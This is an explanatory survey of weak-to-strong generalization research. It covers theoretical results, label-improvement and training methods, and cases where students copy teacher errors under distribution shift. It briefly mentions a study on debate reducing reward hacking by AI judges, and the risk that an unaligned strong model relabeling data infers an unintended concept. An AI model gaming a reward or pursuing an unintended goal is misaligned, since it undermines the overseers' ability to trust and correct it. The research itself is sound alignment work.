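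Wu and Sahai studied a teacher that learns from n correctly labeled examples and then labels a much larger set, whose size is n raised to a power above 1. If the power were 1.5, a teacher trained on 10,000 examples would label a million. In the regime they studied, the teacher's accuracy falls toward 50% as n grows without limit. The student's accuracy also falls toward 50% if there are too few weak labels, but approaches 100% if there are enough. In some cases, the same strong model would still be guessing if it trained directly on the teacher's n correct labels, so a large number of very inaccurate labels can be more useful than a small number of correct ones.

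The student in this model can represent the teacher's rule exactly, and the misfit theorems do not guarantee any gain for such a student. But those theorems apply to a student that matches its teacher as closely as possible on all inputs. Wu and Sahai's student has more weights than labels, so it can match the teacher on every training example and still differ from it on new ones.

The proof assumes Gaussian features and concerns the limit of ever larger datasets. So it shows that near-random labels can be enough, but not how many a particular language model would need.

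### A gain without pretraining, and its limit

Medvedev, Lyu, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) used no pretraining in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The teacher and student are both two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer, but the student is much wider, meaning its first layer has many more units. The teacher learns the task as well as its width allows. The student then trains on the teacher's answers, with its second-layer weights starting at zero, and the researchers stop the training early.

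Early stopping helps because the student learns some parts of the teacher's answers faster than others. After training for time t, a very wide student has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each part, where ψ tends to be larger for simple patterns than for intricate ones. If the correct answer is a pattern with ψ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes are patterns with ψ = 0.01, then at t = 5 the student has copied 99.3% of the correct pattern and only 4.9% of the mistakes. If training never stopped, the student would copy everything and be exactly as good as its teacher.

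Medvedev and colleagues proved that when the units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, the student's error is at most roughly the teacher's error to the power of 1.49. For linear units the exponent is 2. A teacher's error of 0.01, measured as a fraction of the variation in the correct answers, would become about 0.001 with ReLUs and 0.0001 with linear units, ignoring constant and slowly growing factors. They also proved that the student's error cannot be much smaller than the square of the teacher's, even if pretraining gives the student better features.

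A simple case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the correct answer is a single pattern, and the teacher is a small network trained as well as possible, with a squared error of 0.2. Its answers contain 80% of the pattern plus some stray patterns. The missing 20% contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the error, and the stray patterns contribute the other 0.16. A student that filtered out every stray pattern would still copy only 80% of the correct one, so its error would be 0.04.

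A wide student trained on correct answers could reach an error close to zero, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) here is (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.20, or 0.8. If the teacher's error were 0.5, the student could recover at most half of the gap. A weaker teacher leaves a larger gap, but the student can recover a smaller share of it. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that PGR rose with teacher size on language tasks.

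The proof for ReLU units left a gap between exponents of 1.49 and 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) closed it by assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The paper does not prove this assumption, but its simulations closely match the formulas. An exponent of 2 is attainable if training stops at the right time and the teacher is wide enough to learn the target. If training goes on too long, the gain shrinks and eventually disappears. When the correct answer combines several patterns of different complexity, each may need a different stopping time, in which case no single stopping time achieves the full gain.

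Other studies of simple models found similar results. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that the student's error can follow a better scaling law than the teacher's when training penalizes large weights. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that a nonlinear image network without pretraining could outperform its linear teacher, and that early stopping helped when data was plentiful.

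Medvedev's limit seems to contradict Wu and Sahai, whose student becomes nearly perfect although its teacher is nearly guessing. Much of the difference comes from how they measure success. Suppose a teacher's error is 0.98, so its answers contain only 2% of the correct pattern. A student that filters out everything else outputs 2% of the right number, so its squared error is still about 0.96. But on a yes-or-no question only the sign matters, and shrinking a number to 2% doesn't change its sign, so this student would get every answer right. Most weak-to-strong experiments with language models measure accuracy on such questions, where the limit is much less restrictive.

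### Pretraining as a starting point

In random feature networks, the student does not need pretraining because early stopping already favors the right pattern. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Wei Yao and colleagues, May 2026) studies targets that the student cannot learn from scratch.

Their model describes each input as a list of d numbers. The correct answer depends only on the input's position along one direction, which the student has to find. The function that turns this position into an answer has no linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts in a random direction gets almost no information about which way to turn. Most of the input is noise, but the data varies more along one direction than along the others. The researchers represent pretraining with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabeled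 data. The student starts from this direction, which may or may not be close to the right one.

A random direction in d dimensions has a correlation of about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that training from a random direction makes no real progress when the number of examples is only proportional to d, even if all the labels are correct. The strong ceiling is then lower than the teacher's performance, so the student cannot outperform the teacher.

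If the student starts close enough to the right direction, however, training pulls it toward that direction with a strength of at least μ times its distance, while the teacher's errors can push it away with a strength of at most φ. The pull is stronger whenever the distance is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.05, the student keeps improving on average until its distance is about 0.1. Random variation between training steps adds to the final error.

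Yao and colleagues proved that, under further conditions on the data, the teacher and the learning rate, the student stays within the region and its expected error has a limit set largely by φ/μ. The theorem does not quite prove weak-to-strong generalization, because it limits the student's distance from the right direction but does not establish how far away the teacher is. The researchers argue that the teacher is not guaranteed to be inside the region, which is weaker than showing that it is outside.

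For three example functions, the proof guarantees a region that extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction. In simulations, the boundary was as far as about 50 degrees away. In one simulation, a student whose starting correlation was 0.1 never beat its teacher. Students that started at 0.7 or more quickly passed the teacher, then leveled off. With much longer training, their error rose slowly back toward the teacher's.

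The researchers also tested real language models on reward modeling, using checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The two datasets covered the harmlessness and helpfulness of responses. The researchers froze each student and trained only a linear layer on top of it with the teacher's weak labels, repeating this with five random seeds on the helpfulness data.

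Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia pretraining checkpoints did poorly and showed essentially no weak-to-strong generalization. Accuracy then improved and leveled off above the teacher's, though it kept fluctuating. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, though they also describe the improvement as progressive.

They also measured how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from each checkpoint's activations. On Pythia and the harmlessness data, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy and was a better predictor than the usual pretraining loss. The relationship is partly built into the experiment, since the student was itself a linear classifier on those activations and could use only what such a classifier can read. The measure is still useful because a developer with some correct labels could run the same check before starting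 weak-to-strong training.

### Bringing out a feature the student has only partly learned

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, May 2026) assumes that pretraining gives the student a subspace, a limited set of dimensions that contains the right direction, rather than a starting point near that direction. The student then has to find the direction within the subspace.

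In this setup, the reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The teacher is a smaller network that has specialized in one task and is nearly aligned with that task's direction. The student generates its own training inputs, which lie almost entirely in the target task's subspace, and the teacher scores them, whereas OpenAI's student trained on a fixed dataset. The training procedure then transforms the scores to make the direction easier to detect, which works only if the reward function gives the same value for opposite inputs.

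Awano and Suzuki proved that a substantial share of the target neurons align with the right direction in about s^(3/2) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace. The number of steps hardly depends on d, the full number of input dimensions. The student also keeps what it learned in pretraining about the other tasks, if those tasks have more neurons than the target task or carry less weight in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning, on correct labels and inputs spread over all d dimensions, can destroy that knowledge. If another task's direction resembles the target's, that task's neurons move to the target direction before the target's own neurons do.

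They checked this in a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions, a subspace of 128, and two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3. Ignoring constants, the theory predicts that the weakly supervised student needs on the order of 1,450 steps and ordinary fine-tuning about 100 million. After 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the target neurons that met the theorem's conditions had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, and the other task's neurons still had an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not yet converged, but the other task's neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

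The weakly supervised student in this comparison learns quickly because it trains on inputs from the right subspace. It would presumably learn at least as well from correct labels on the same inputs, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. A weak model is useful because it can label anything the student generates, while correct labels from people are expensive.

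The paper also means something different by surpassing the teacher, namely that the student learns the task while keeping other abilities that the teacher never had. The theorem does not show that the student becomes better at the task the teacher taught, because the student's error in finding the target direction cannot fall below the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki did not analyze how the network's second layer learns, so they did not prove that the student's reward predictions improve. OpenAI's experiments found improvement on the taught task, which this theory does not yet explain.

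### Where the predictions differ

In all of these models, the student can represent what the task requires before it is trained on weak labels. Pretraining usually provides this ability, though in random feature networks width is enough. The models imply different ways for a developer to make the gain larger.

According to Wu and Sahai and to Dong and colleagues, more weak labels should help because the teacher's errors average out. Shin and colleagues would expect more labels to help only if the added data includes more overlapping examples. In the random feature model, the student already has unlimited weak labels and gains only by stopping training early.

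In Wu and Sahai's model, the student hardly needs a better teacher. In the random feature model, a better teacher increases the share of the gap that the student can recover, and in Awano and Suzuki's model, the teacher's quality determines how closely the student can approach the right direction. The teacher's errors also limit the student in Yao's model, but only if the student has had enough relevant pretraining. More pretraining data does not help if it has little to do with the task.

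Reward modeling, where plain imitation did worst in OpenAI's tests, is a good case for comparing these explanations. Too little pretraining is an unlikely cause, since the students included GPT-4. GPT-4's pretraining may have been poorly aligned with what people prefer in a chatbot's answers, or the data may have included too few comparisons in which the teacher could recognize one good reason for a preference while the student could learn another.

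OpenAI got an improvement by first fine-tuning the student on the unlabeled text, which favors an explanation based on the student's features. This step did not change the teacher's labels or the overlap density, so neither can account for the improvement. Awano and Suzuki suggest that it concentrates the student on the relevant inputs, but they warn that it could also pull the neurons for other tasks toward the target. The labels and overlap density may still account for the rest of the gap. An experiment could test this by varying the overlap density and the pretraining checkpoint on the same preference data.

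## Which training methods improved on plain imitation?

Most methods that outside researchers proposed beat plain imitation in the researchers' own tests, often by only a few percentage points. Some researchers made the weak labels more accurate or combined several teachers. Others changed the student's loss, as OpenAI had done with the auxiliary confidence loss, or had the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them. The last approach led to a dispute about whether plain imitation works at all when the student must write whole answers.

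### Better weak labels

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of improving the labels on SciQ, a science question dataset included with OpenAI's code. In the first experiments, the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 model and the students were the three larger ones.

The team trained 17 copies of the teacher, each on a different random sample of the training data, and had them vote on every label. This technique, called bagging, cancels out mistakes that the copies do not share. It raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. Two of the students improved by 1.9 and 1.2 points, but the largest stayed at 68.2%. All three students now did slightly worse than the voting teachers, so weak-to-strong generalization disappeared even though the labels were better.

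With seven copies of GPT-2 medium as the teacher, the largest student's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 73.8%. Combining classifiers from 13 different layers of GPT-2 medium produced more accurate labels than the seven copies did (71.9% versus 71.4%) but a less accurate student (73.1%). Sang and colleagues think the seven copies trained a better student because their mistakes were more varied. That is plausible, but the test set had only 2,000 examples, so chance could easily move a score by a point.

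Boosting, which trains each new teacher mainly on the examples that earlier teachers got wrong, did not help. By the third round of one version, the new teacher was right only 52% of the time, and the students mostly did no better than before.

The team got a larger gain from scalable oversight, in which the strong model helped the weak one label data. The teacher was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with no training on SciQ, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

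1. The weak model writes background notes for a few questions, to show what such notes should look like.
2. The strong model, before any fine-tuning, sees these examples and writes notes for every question.
3. The weak model reads the notes and decides whether the proposed answer is correct.
4. The strong model trains on 5,000 of these labels, half "yes" and half "no".

The notes raised the accuracy of the labels from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's accuracy from 82.6% to 84.8%. Repeating the labeling 11 times and combining the results raised label accuracy by another 1.9 points but student accuracy by only 0.3. The student was already much more accurate than its teacher, so it may have had little left to gain from cleaner labels.

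Showing the student how confident the teacher was helped about as much. In another test, the student saw five weakly labeled examples in its prompt instead of being trained. Better labels raised its accuracy only from 81.9% to 82.1%, but adding the teacher's confidence to the original labels raised it to 83.6%.

Debate did not help. Two copies of the strong model argued for and against each answer for up to three rounds before the weak model judged it. The weak model's accuracy was 67.6% without debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. The student's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one case, the weak model correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject matter of organic chemistry when asked directly, but accepted it after reading the arguments.

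Sang and colleagues blamed the debaters, which had no training in following instructions, and the amount of text a small model had to read. A later result fits the idea that debate needs suitable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts held up best when the first debater could answer its opponent, and worst when there was no opponent. In preliminary tests with a normal judge, the first debater's extra turn made no difference. Debate may therefore help weak judges most, provided they can follow the arguments.

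Another way to get cleaner labels is to identify the uncertain ones. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) proposes asking the teacher the same question in several wordings and measuring uncertainty by the entropy of its answers. With ten wordings, the entropy is 0.47 bits if nine answers agree and 1 bit if they split five to five. Training then leaves out the uncertain labels or gives them less weight. The method beat the baselines on four datasets and works without knowing the correct answers, but it cannot detect a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

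### Several specialized teachers

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, replaced the single teacher with specialists, since people supervising a superhuman model could also divide the work by expertise. They first tested how the teacher's quality affects the student by giving AlexNet, the weak image classifier, different amounts of training. The performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the teacher got worse.

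They then trained two, four and eight AlexNet classifiers on separate groups of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With eight, each specialist covered 125 categories. The student was a classifier on top of DINOv2, a much stronger image network. The difficulty is deciding which specialist should label a given photograph when nobody knows what it shows. Liu and Alahi let the student choose:

1. The student first learns from one generalist teacher, as in plain imitation.
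2. For each photograph, the method picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current guess.
3. That specialist supplies the label, which may differ from the student's guess.
4. The method discards labels that look wrong. The specialist's answer has to be among the top three guesses of a student trained for that specialty, which in turn has to agree with the general student.
5. The student trains on what is left, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

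Suppose a photograph shows a husky and the student guesses "husky". A specialist in dogs rates that answer as likely and a specialist in vehicles does not, so the dog specialist labels the photograph. If the student had guessed "malamute", another sled dog, the dog specialist could still have corrected it. If the student had guessed "fur coat", the wrong specialist would probably have labeled the photograph.

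With eight specialists, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the single teacher. On DomainNet, six specialists each covered one style of image, such as sketches or paintings, and the gain was 17% when the labels were single categories and 14% when they were probabilities.

Part of the ImageNet gain comes from how the problem is divided, because choosing the right specialist rules out 875 of the 1,000 categories. If an all-knowing judge had made the choice, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The student's choices captured about two thirds of that improvement. Superhuman work may not divide so neatly among human experts, because some of it may lie outside everyone's specialty. Liu and Alahi tested only images and say it is unclear whether the results carry over to language or reward modeling.

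### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

Most experiments train the teacher on the same kind of data that it later labels, but people supervising a superhuman model may have to judge things they have never seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training the teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. With plain imitation, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

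RAVEN trains the student on a weighted average of predictions from several weak teachers, which differ in their random starting points, and learns how much weight to give each one. At first, all teachers have equal weight and the student trains only on examples where they agree. The method then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. Without the first stage, the most weight could go to whichever teacher's predictions happened to be most like the student's at the start.

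RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. It improved results by 55% on images and 57% on text classification compared with the best rival method on each kind of task. These are relative figures, so they can look large if the rivals gained little.

Jeon and colleagues also trained a model to write answers, a step that Burns and colleagues had left out of their reward modeling experiments. Teachers with 0.5 billion parameters learned to judge which of two answers was more helpful, then judged which of two was more harmless. A student with 7 billion parameters trained on these judgments using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones without a separate reward model. RAVEN did 33% better than the best alternative when GPT-4o compared the answers.

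Jeon and colleagues could not apply the confidence loss here because the outputs of the weak and strong models did not correspond to each other.

### An adaptive confidence loss

The confidence loss is easier to apply to images, which usually have a fixed set of possible labels. In OpenAI's version, the weight on the student's own prediction does not depend on the example. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate weight for each image, so the student can rely more on its own prediction when there is good reason to.

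Their formula uses exponentials of cross-entropies, but it simplifies to

weight on the student's own answer = q / (p + q)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to its own top answer, and q is the probability it assigns to the teacher's top answer. If the two models have the same top answer, p equals q and the weight is 0.5. Suppose instead that the student assigns 0.9 to "husky" and 0.05 to the teacher's answer, "malamute". The weight is then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the training follows the teacher almost entirely.

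This is the opposite of the stated aim, because the student gets the least independence when it is most confident that the teacher is wrong. If the experiments used the formula as published, the gains may come mostly from making the student more confident where it already agrees with the teacher.

The gains were small. Guo and colleagues tested five teacher-student pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with the student learning only from the teacher's labels. OpenAI's original loss beat plain imitation in four of the five pairs, and by 0.5 points on average across all five. The adaptive loss beat the original in every pair, by another 0.3 points on average. With MobileNet-V2 as the teacher and ResNet50 as the student, plain imitation recovered 48% of the performance gap, the original loss 56% and the adaptive loss 58%.

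The new loss does have a practical advantage, because the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that losses based on reverse KL are practical because they don't need extra teachers or a complicated training process.

### Should the strong model rewrite the labels?

Mistakes are harder to handle in written answers than in yes-or-no labels. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that an error can affect a single word, a passage or the whole response. A student that imitates a bad solution to a math problem learns to write bad solutions.

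Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* that plain imitation is the wrong approach for such tasks. In their framework, a pretrained strong model can already answer in several ways, called concepts, and alignment means getting it to use the right one. The weak teacher uses the right concept but gets many answers wrong.

Their main example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. They asked Falcon 7B, a weak model, who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a convincing pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should copy the voice but not the mistake, and plain imitation cannot separate the two.

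For a simplified linear version of this problem, they proved that plain imitation leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The trained student ends up somewhere between the teacher, which gives wrong answers, and its own starting point, which uses the wrong concept. If each has a squared error of 0.4, a student pulled equally toward both has a squared error of at least 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2, however many weak labels it sees.

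This is consistent with the misfit theorems, which do not guarantee any gain for a student that can reproduce its teacher's mistakes exactly, as this one can. If the teacher's errors were random instead of systematic, enough labels would average them out here as well.

Somerstep and colleagues propose relabeling the data first, which they call refinement:

1. Set aside a few of the weakly labeled examples.
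2. Put these examples in a prompt for the untuned strong model, followed by a new question.
3. Have the strong model write its own answer, and repeat this for all the remaining questions.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on these new answers.

The strong model learns from the examples what kind of answer people want and supplies the content from its own knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the film question with Paul Newman, still in a pirate voice.

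They also proved that the strong model will eventually work out the right concept from flawed examples, provided that it treats the examples as independent evidence. Apart from constant factors, the error from choosing a wrong concept is at most

(initial weight of the wrong concept / initial weight of the right one) × e^(−ρn)

where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ is smaller for a weaker teacher. Suppose the strong model starts out nine times as likely to use its normal voice as a pirate voice. With ten examples and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 9 × e^(−5), or about 0.06. With a weaker teacher and a ρ of 0.25, it is about 0.74, so the prompt would need more examples.

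The teachers were small open models, and the students were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. On the pirate task, GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 for content and style. The students' content scores were well below those of the untuned models after plain imitation, but close to or above them after relabeling.

The team also compared relabeling with two of OpenAI's methods, using GPT-4o mini and 100 questions that test truthfulness. Averaged over four teachers, relabeling scored 7.3 for both content and style. Passing the labels through GPT-3.5 Turbo first, as in OpenAI's chain of models, scored 7.3 for style but only 3.8 for content. The third method was a substitute for the confidence loss, because the team could not train OpenAI's models with a custom loss. They trained the student on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one from the student itself. This method scored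 6.9 for content and 3.8 for style. Half of the training answers were in the student's usual voice, so the low style score is weak evidence about the real confidence loss.

On math problems, plain imitation never improved GPT-3.5 Turbo and often made it much worse, with every teacher and on both datasets (GSM8K and MATH), but relabeling improved it. GPT-4o mini did better with relabeling than with plain imitation, but gained little over the untuned model. The weak answers for this experiment came from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) by Yang, Ma and Liu, who had independently developed a similar method.

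These results led Somerstep and colleagues to propose a stricter definition, under which weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the student beats the untuned strong model as well as its teacher. This is a sensible test because a developer has no reason to train the student on weak labels if the untuned model does at least as well. In OpenAI's earlier chess experiments, some students beat their teachers but not the untuned strong model.

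Researchers at the University of Michigan led the project and acknowledged "a gift from OpenAI" along with US government funding. They did not name the Fast Grants program, so it is only possible that the gift was another Fast Grant.

### The case against relabeling

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) made the main criticism in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They argue that relabeling also leaves an error that more training data cannot remove. Four of the five researchers had worked on the earlier paper.

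Their reason is that the strong model has to guess the concept from a flawed teacher's examples without knowing how the teacher is flawed. If it guesses wrong 10% of the time, 10% of its new answers use the wrong concept, and a student trained on a million of them learns that mixture as faithfully as one trained on a thousand. The earlier theorem still holds in its own setting, where adding examples to each prompt makes wrong guesses rarer. But a prompt can hold only so many examples, and the new paper also covers teachers whose flaws make one concept look like another.

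In the earlier experiments, the student trained by relabeling kept its accuracy but did not fully learn the pirate style. On AlpacaEval, a second set of 100 questions, it averaged 5.7 for style, compared with 7.0 for the chain of models.

In the new paper, Somerstep and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on GSM8K after three kinds of training. Plain imitation taught it nothing useful, but relabeling helped. Training on GPT-4o's answers, which they used as a stand-in for correct ones, helped more. Yang, Ma and Liu had found the same shortfall.

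The researchers proposed an alternative that avoids this error in theory. In a toy version, they collected many answers from a strong model that used the desired persona only some of the time. They clustered these answers and trained the model only on the cluster closest to the weak labels. The model learned the persona and kept its accuracy. The researchers call the general procedure idealized and say it may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. It also needs a strong model that already gives the desired kind of answer some of the time, which this experiment guaranteed.

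Both papers support relabeling over plain imitation when the student writes whole answers and can easily copy the teacher's mistakes. They provide much less evidence about yes-or-no questions, on which OpenAI's students had usually beaten their teachers. Relabeling relies on an unaligned model to interpret what people want, and the model may infer a different concept from the one they meant. Neither paper resolves this safety risk, which also applies to the strong model's notes in Sang and colleagues' experiments.

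### How far the results can be compared

| Study | Teacher | Student | Task | Plain imitation | Method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sang and colleagues | Seven GPT-2 medium models voting | GPT-2 XL | SciQ | 73.0% | 73.8% | Not in the comparison |
| Sang and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, with the strong model's notes | Qwen 7B | SciQ | 82.6% | 84.8% | Not in the comparison |
| Sang and colleagues | Qwen 1.8B, after three rounds of debate | Qwen 7B | SciQ | 82.6% | 82.2% | Not in the comparison |
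| Liu and Alahi | Eight AlexNet specialists | DINOv2 | ImageNet | PGR with one generalist teacher | PGR more than 15% higher | PGR of 1 |
| Guo and colleagues | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 74.7% | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | ShuffleNet-V1 | ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Gemma | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K math problems | No better than untuned, often worse | Better than untuned | Higher still, using GPT-4o's answers |
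| Jeon and colleagues | Several Qwen2.5 0.5B models | Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless answers | One of three rival methods | 33% better than the best rival | Not in the comparison |

Only figures in the same row are directly comparable. The two experiments on SciQ differ, for example, because the GPT-2 teachers had trained on the task and the Qwen teacher had not. Without a ceiling, a gain of 2 points could be most of what was possible or a small part of it. The PGR can be calculated for the two CIFAR-100 rows, where it rises from 0.48 to 0.58 in the first and from 0.74 to 0.81 in the second.

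### Dependence on correct labels

Some of these methods would lose part of their advantage on a superhuman task, where nobody has the correct labels. Guo and colleagues say their approach can surpass a strong model trained on the full dataset, but on CIFAR-100 it did so only when the student also trained on the correct labels. With the teacher's labels alone, all five students did worse than the same networks trained on correct labels.

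Other uses of correct labels are less obvious. Sang and colleagues combined 13 layers of the teacher because its accuracy peaked at that number, which they could know only by checking its answers. They used the weak labels to decide when to stop training their Qwen student, so a developer could do the same. Jeon and colleagues chose the learning rate and the lengths of training and of its first stage separately for each experiment, by testing several values on held-out data. On a superhuman task, a developer would have to run that search on weak labels, which could favor settings that make the student copy its teacher.

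Choosing a method has the same problem. Boosting and debate both seemed reasonable, but Sang and colleagues had to check the students' answers to learn that both had failed.

### Which gains others have reproduced

Independent groups have tested OpenAI's confidence loss more than the other methods. Guo and colleagues found small gains on images, and EleutherAI's results on language were inconclusive, but both groups worked with much narrower gaps between teacher and student than OpenAI's widest.

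Two groups developed relabeling at about the same time, and both found evidence for it. This is the best evidence for any of the newer methods, although both groups used the same weak answers for the math problems. Later critics dispute how close relabeling can get to the ceiling, but not that it beats plain imitation.

Jeon and colleagues reran the confidence loss, OpenAI's chain of models, the adaptive loss and co-supervised learning, but only to compare them with RAVEN. For co-supervised learning, they used the version Liu and Alahi had designed for different image styles instead of the ImageNet version, because it suited their problem better. The comparison therefore tests how well these methods handle unfamiliar data more than whether the original gains can be replicated.

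## Where did students inherit their teachers' errors?

Burns and colleagues warned that the students in their experiments may surpass their teachers more easily than a superhuman model would, and named two differences from the real problem that could cause this. Other groups have since varied the experiment and found conditions in which the student repeats its teacher's mistakes or loses something other than accuracy.

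### Two ways the experiment may be too easy

A superhuman model could probably copy people's errors more easily than today's students can copy those of small models, a difference the paper calls imitation saliency and Burns also raised in his talk. Small models and people may also make different kinds of errors, so a method that filters out one kind could miss the other.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. Large models are pretrained on text that includes many examples of people doing the test tasks well, so the weak labels only have to bring out an ability that the student has already seen demonstrated. Nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance, so a superhuman model may acquire such abilities less directly, and weak labels may be less effective at bringing them out. In the checkpoint experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,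 students from the earliest stages of pretraining gained almost nothing, which is consistent with this worry. The experiments do not show whether later students did better because they had seen the task or because they had become more capable in general.

### Teachers labeling unfamiliar data

People also make mistakes when a subject is unfamiliar. A radiologist who is used to one type of scan may misread scans from another machine. Jeon and colleagues, who found that corrupted photographs often left the student worse than its teacher, also tested larger changes of this kind. AlexNet learned from images from one set of places or dates and then labeled images from others for a much stronger network:

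| Images that the teacher labeled | Teacher | Student, plain imitation | Student, RAVEN with three teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

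With no change in the data, plain imitation recovered about 61% of the performance gap. Across the three changed datasets, it recovered an average of 1.8%, and on satellite images the student did worse than its teacher. The student was capable of higher accuracy, since the same network identified almost 95% of the wildlife photographs when trained on correct labels.

RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each teacher, raised the average PGR to 16.1%, still leaving most of the gap. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over a simple average of the three teachers' predictions, which reached 10.4%. Averaging alone accounted for 8.6 of the 14.3 percentage points that RAVEN gained over plain imitation.

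Plain imitation held up better on text. When the teacher had to judge product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, the student recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap, depending on the models, and RAVEN recovered between 54% and 86%. RAVEN helped much less on medical questions. A teacher trained on Indian exam questions labeled 25.7% of US exam questions correctly, which is close to chance if each question has four options. A 70-billion-parameter medical model scored 27.6% with plain imitation and 27.7% with RAVEN, against a ceiling of 36.4%. RAVEN can shift weight toward the better teachers, but none of the teachers did well on these questions.

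Using teachers trained on helpfulness to judge harmlessness made little difference. Students that simply imitated these teachers recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the teachers had trained on harmlessness. However, the students of the helpfulness-trained teachers had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the loss from the mismatch.

In most of these tests, the teachers differed only in their random starting points. Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the diversity of human annotators. When they trained the image teachers on separate locations, hospitals or time periods, RAVEN recovered 10.5% of the gap, while plain imitation did slightly worse than the teachers. RAVEN relies on some teachers being better than others, so if everyone who could supervise a superhuman model shared a misconception, no weighting of the teachers would remove it.

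### When the mix of examples changes

A teacher can also learn an accidental pattern from its data. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow and fail to recognize a cow in a desert. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and the rare examples that break the pattern are the minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what happens when the minority group's share of the training data differs between the teacher and the student.

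In their theory, the teacher and student both fit linear functions to pretrained features and could both represent the correct answer. The student's features separate the object from its background better. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels, their errors are proportional to

teacher: k + m × (minority share in the test − minority share in the teacher's data)²

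student: 1 + m × (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the teacher's data)²

Here k is the number of features the teacher uses for each one that the task requires, and m measures how different the two groups look to the teacher. Suppose k is 3, m is 50, the teacher's data is 40% minority and the test data is 50%. The teacher's error is 3 + 50 × 0.01, or 3.5 units. If the student's data is also 40% minority, the student's error is 1. If the student's data is only 10% minority, its error is 1 + 50 × 0.09, or 5.5, which is worse than the teacher's. More weak labels would not help, because the formula already assumes there are plenty.

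A teacher's labels are most reliable, on average, when the examples come in the same mix as its training data. A student trained on a different mix learns more from examples that the teacher labels unreliably. So if the teacher learned from imbalanced data, collecting balanced data for the student can make the student worse.

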